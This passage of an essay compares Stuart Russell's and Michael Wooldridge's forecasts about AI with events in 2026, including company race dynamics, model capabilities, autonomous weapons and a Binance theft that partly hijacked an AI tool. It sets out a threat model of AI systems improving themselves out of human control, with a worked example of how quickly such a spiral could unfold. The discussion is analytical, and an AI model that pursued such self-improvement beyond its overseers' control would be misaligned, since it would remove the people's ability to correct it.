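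Russell has become much less confident that companies' interests will keep people safe. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that the heads of the big AI companies understood the danger but felt trapped by pressure from investors (Gairola, 2026, *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human'*). He accused governments of letting them play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. Wooldridge made a very similar point in a Guardian interview quoted in Robots and Startups, saying that a few very rich companies claim to be afraid of what they are building but carry on because they think somebody else will build it if they stop.

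A small example shows how a race can defeat the motive Russell was counting on. Two companies each decide whether to hurry. A company that hurries takes 10 from a careful rival but nothing from one that also hurries. Each company that hurries also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both would lose 200, which is an expected loss of 4 each. If its rival is careful, a company gets 6 (10 − 4) by hurrying and 0 by being careful. If its rival hurries, it gets −8 (−4 − 4) by hurrying and −14 (−10 − 4) by being careful. Each company therefore does better by hurrying whatever the other does, and both end up with −8 when they could have had 0.

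In this example, a company would gain from caution only if the disaster cost it more than 500. But a company can't lose more than it has, and in a large enough disaster other people would bear most of the losses. This weakness in Russell's argument would remain even if every company adopted Microsoft's code. It also explains why company heads might ask governments to restrain all the companies at once. According to Axios, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown.

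Russell's demands have changed accordingly. In 2021 he thought AI's momentum looked unstoppable, and he put his hopes in a new design and codes of conduct. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), a fuller text of the Munich interview, he says that general-purpose AI should be allowed only once there is a way to make it safe that scientists find convincing and the public broadly accepts. Companies would have to prove that it is safe and useful. He admits that "safe" is easy to define for an aircraft but hard for AI, which is a serious problem for a law that would depend on the word.

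He has also become more alarmed. In the debate with Pinker, he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. By February 2026 he was warning that the AI arms race could end in human extinction (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He still thought the technology needed several breakthroughs, so his alarm seems to have grown more because of how companies and governments were behaving than because his timetable had changed.

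### What Wooldridge thought language models could not do

Wooldridge told Evans in December 2023 that a language model was "just a statistical algorithm" that did not think or consider. The abstract of his Faraday lecture, the Royal Society's *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026), still described such systems as failing "many of the most basic tests of rational intelligence" and unable to tell what was true.

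Evidence from 2026 counts against the last claim, that these systems have no grip on what is true. In *TheoPhysEval*, published in October 2026, Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right. The testers had first marked several of its correct answers wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions.

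He was more accurate about how uneven the systems' abilities would be. In November three computer scientists published a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the AI was OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. That month Sarah Wang reran the TASTE test, in which a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, the same model chose correctly less than half the time. The original test had only 92 pairs of proposals, so a score slightly below half could be bad luck, but a model with good judgement would have scored clearly higher.

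According to Hertford College, Wooldridge used the Faraday lecture to contrast language models with programs that compute precise and reliable answers. Mathematical work in 2026 often combines the two, with a language model suggesting a proof and an ordinary program checking every step. Wooldridge had partly expected this in 2023, when he thought that a language model able to call on specialist programs was only a couple of years away. He also told Evans that one model might write while another criticised it, until they agreed on the facts. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents under a single researcher have since produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days.

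So Wooldridge predicted what people would build around language models better than he predicted the limits of the models themselves. His argument that there is no mind behind the screen may still be correct, but he was mistaken to use it to predict what the machine could do. One part of a long interview with him in Bi's *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next* is titled "Why Foundation Models Won't Lead to AGI". The interviewer chose that title, and events haven't settled whether foundation models will lead to AGI.

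### The dangers Wooldridge thought remote

Before the Christmas Lectures, Wooldridge believed the most common fears about AI were "misplaced", according to *Michael Woolridge*, a BBC interview on The Life Scientific. He told Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, that it was "deeply implausible" that machines as intelligent as people would improve themselves until they spiralled out of control. He traced this story back to *Frankenstein* and thought it appealed to a parent's primal fear of a child who turns on them. That appeal could explain why people believe the story, but it isn't evidence for or against it.

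As Wooldridge expected, no machine has taken over. Russell didn't expect a takeover by now either, so the past three years offer little evidence for choosing between their views. However, the first step of the spiral now looks more plausible. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described AI agents at Anthropic working on ten measurable faults in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Amodei's plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which makes sense only if models can help with that work.

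Whether a spiral follows depends on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose a new model takes a year to build. If each model halves the time needed for the next, the following ones take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. These times never add up to more than a year, so in theory any number of models could arrive within that year. If each model is also twice as hard to build as the last, the two effects cancel out and the next still takes a year. Nobody has measured this well enough to call either case implausible. The TASTE results are mildly reassuring, since a machine that can't recognise good research would be slow to improve itself without people.

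Wooldridge also told Bi that the debate about existential risk had become slightly hysterical after the release of ChatGPT and had since calmed down a little. It had picked up again by July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development.

He did take one route to catastrophe seriously on air. In his third Christmas Lecture, he asked whether AI in charge of weapons could start wars by accident, according to Learning on Screen's *The Royal Institution Xmas Lectures 2023*. There is no known case of such a war, but in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway", in a joint statement quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. His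 concern therefore looks more justified than it may have seemed when the lecture aired.

The evidence on his nearer-term fears is mixed. He had imagined a teenager taking worrying symptoms to a chatbot. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68 per cent had asked AI for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. The figure covers every kind of advice and doesn't show how much of it was bad.

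In March 2026 Wooldridge predicted a major AI disaster, and one of his examples was a break-in to an airline's computers. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told the Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI. The theft is therefore a doubtful example of what Wooldridge meant. RNZ's account of his prediction includes no deadline, so the prediction could still come true, but it would be hard to say when it had failed.
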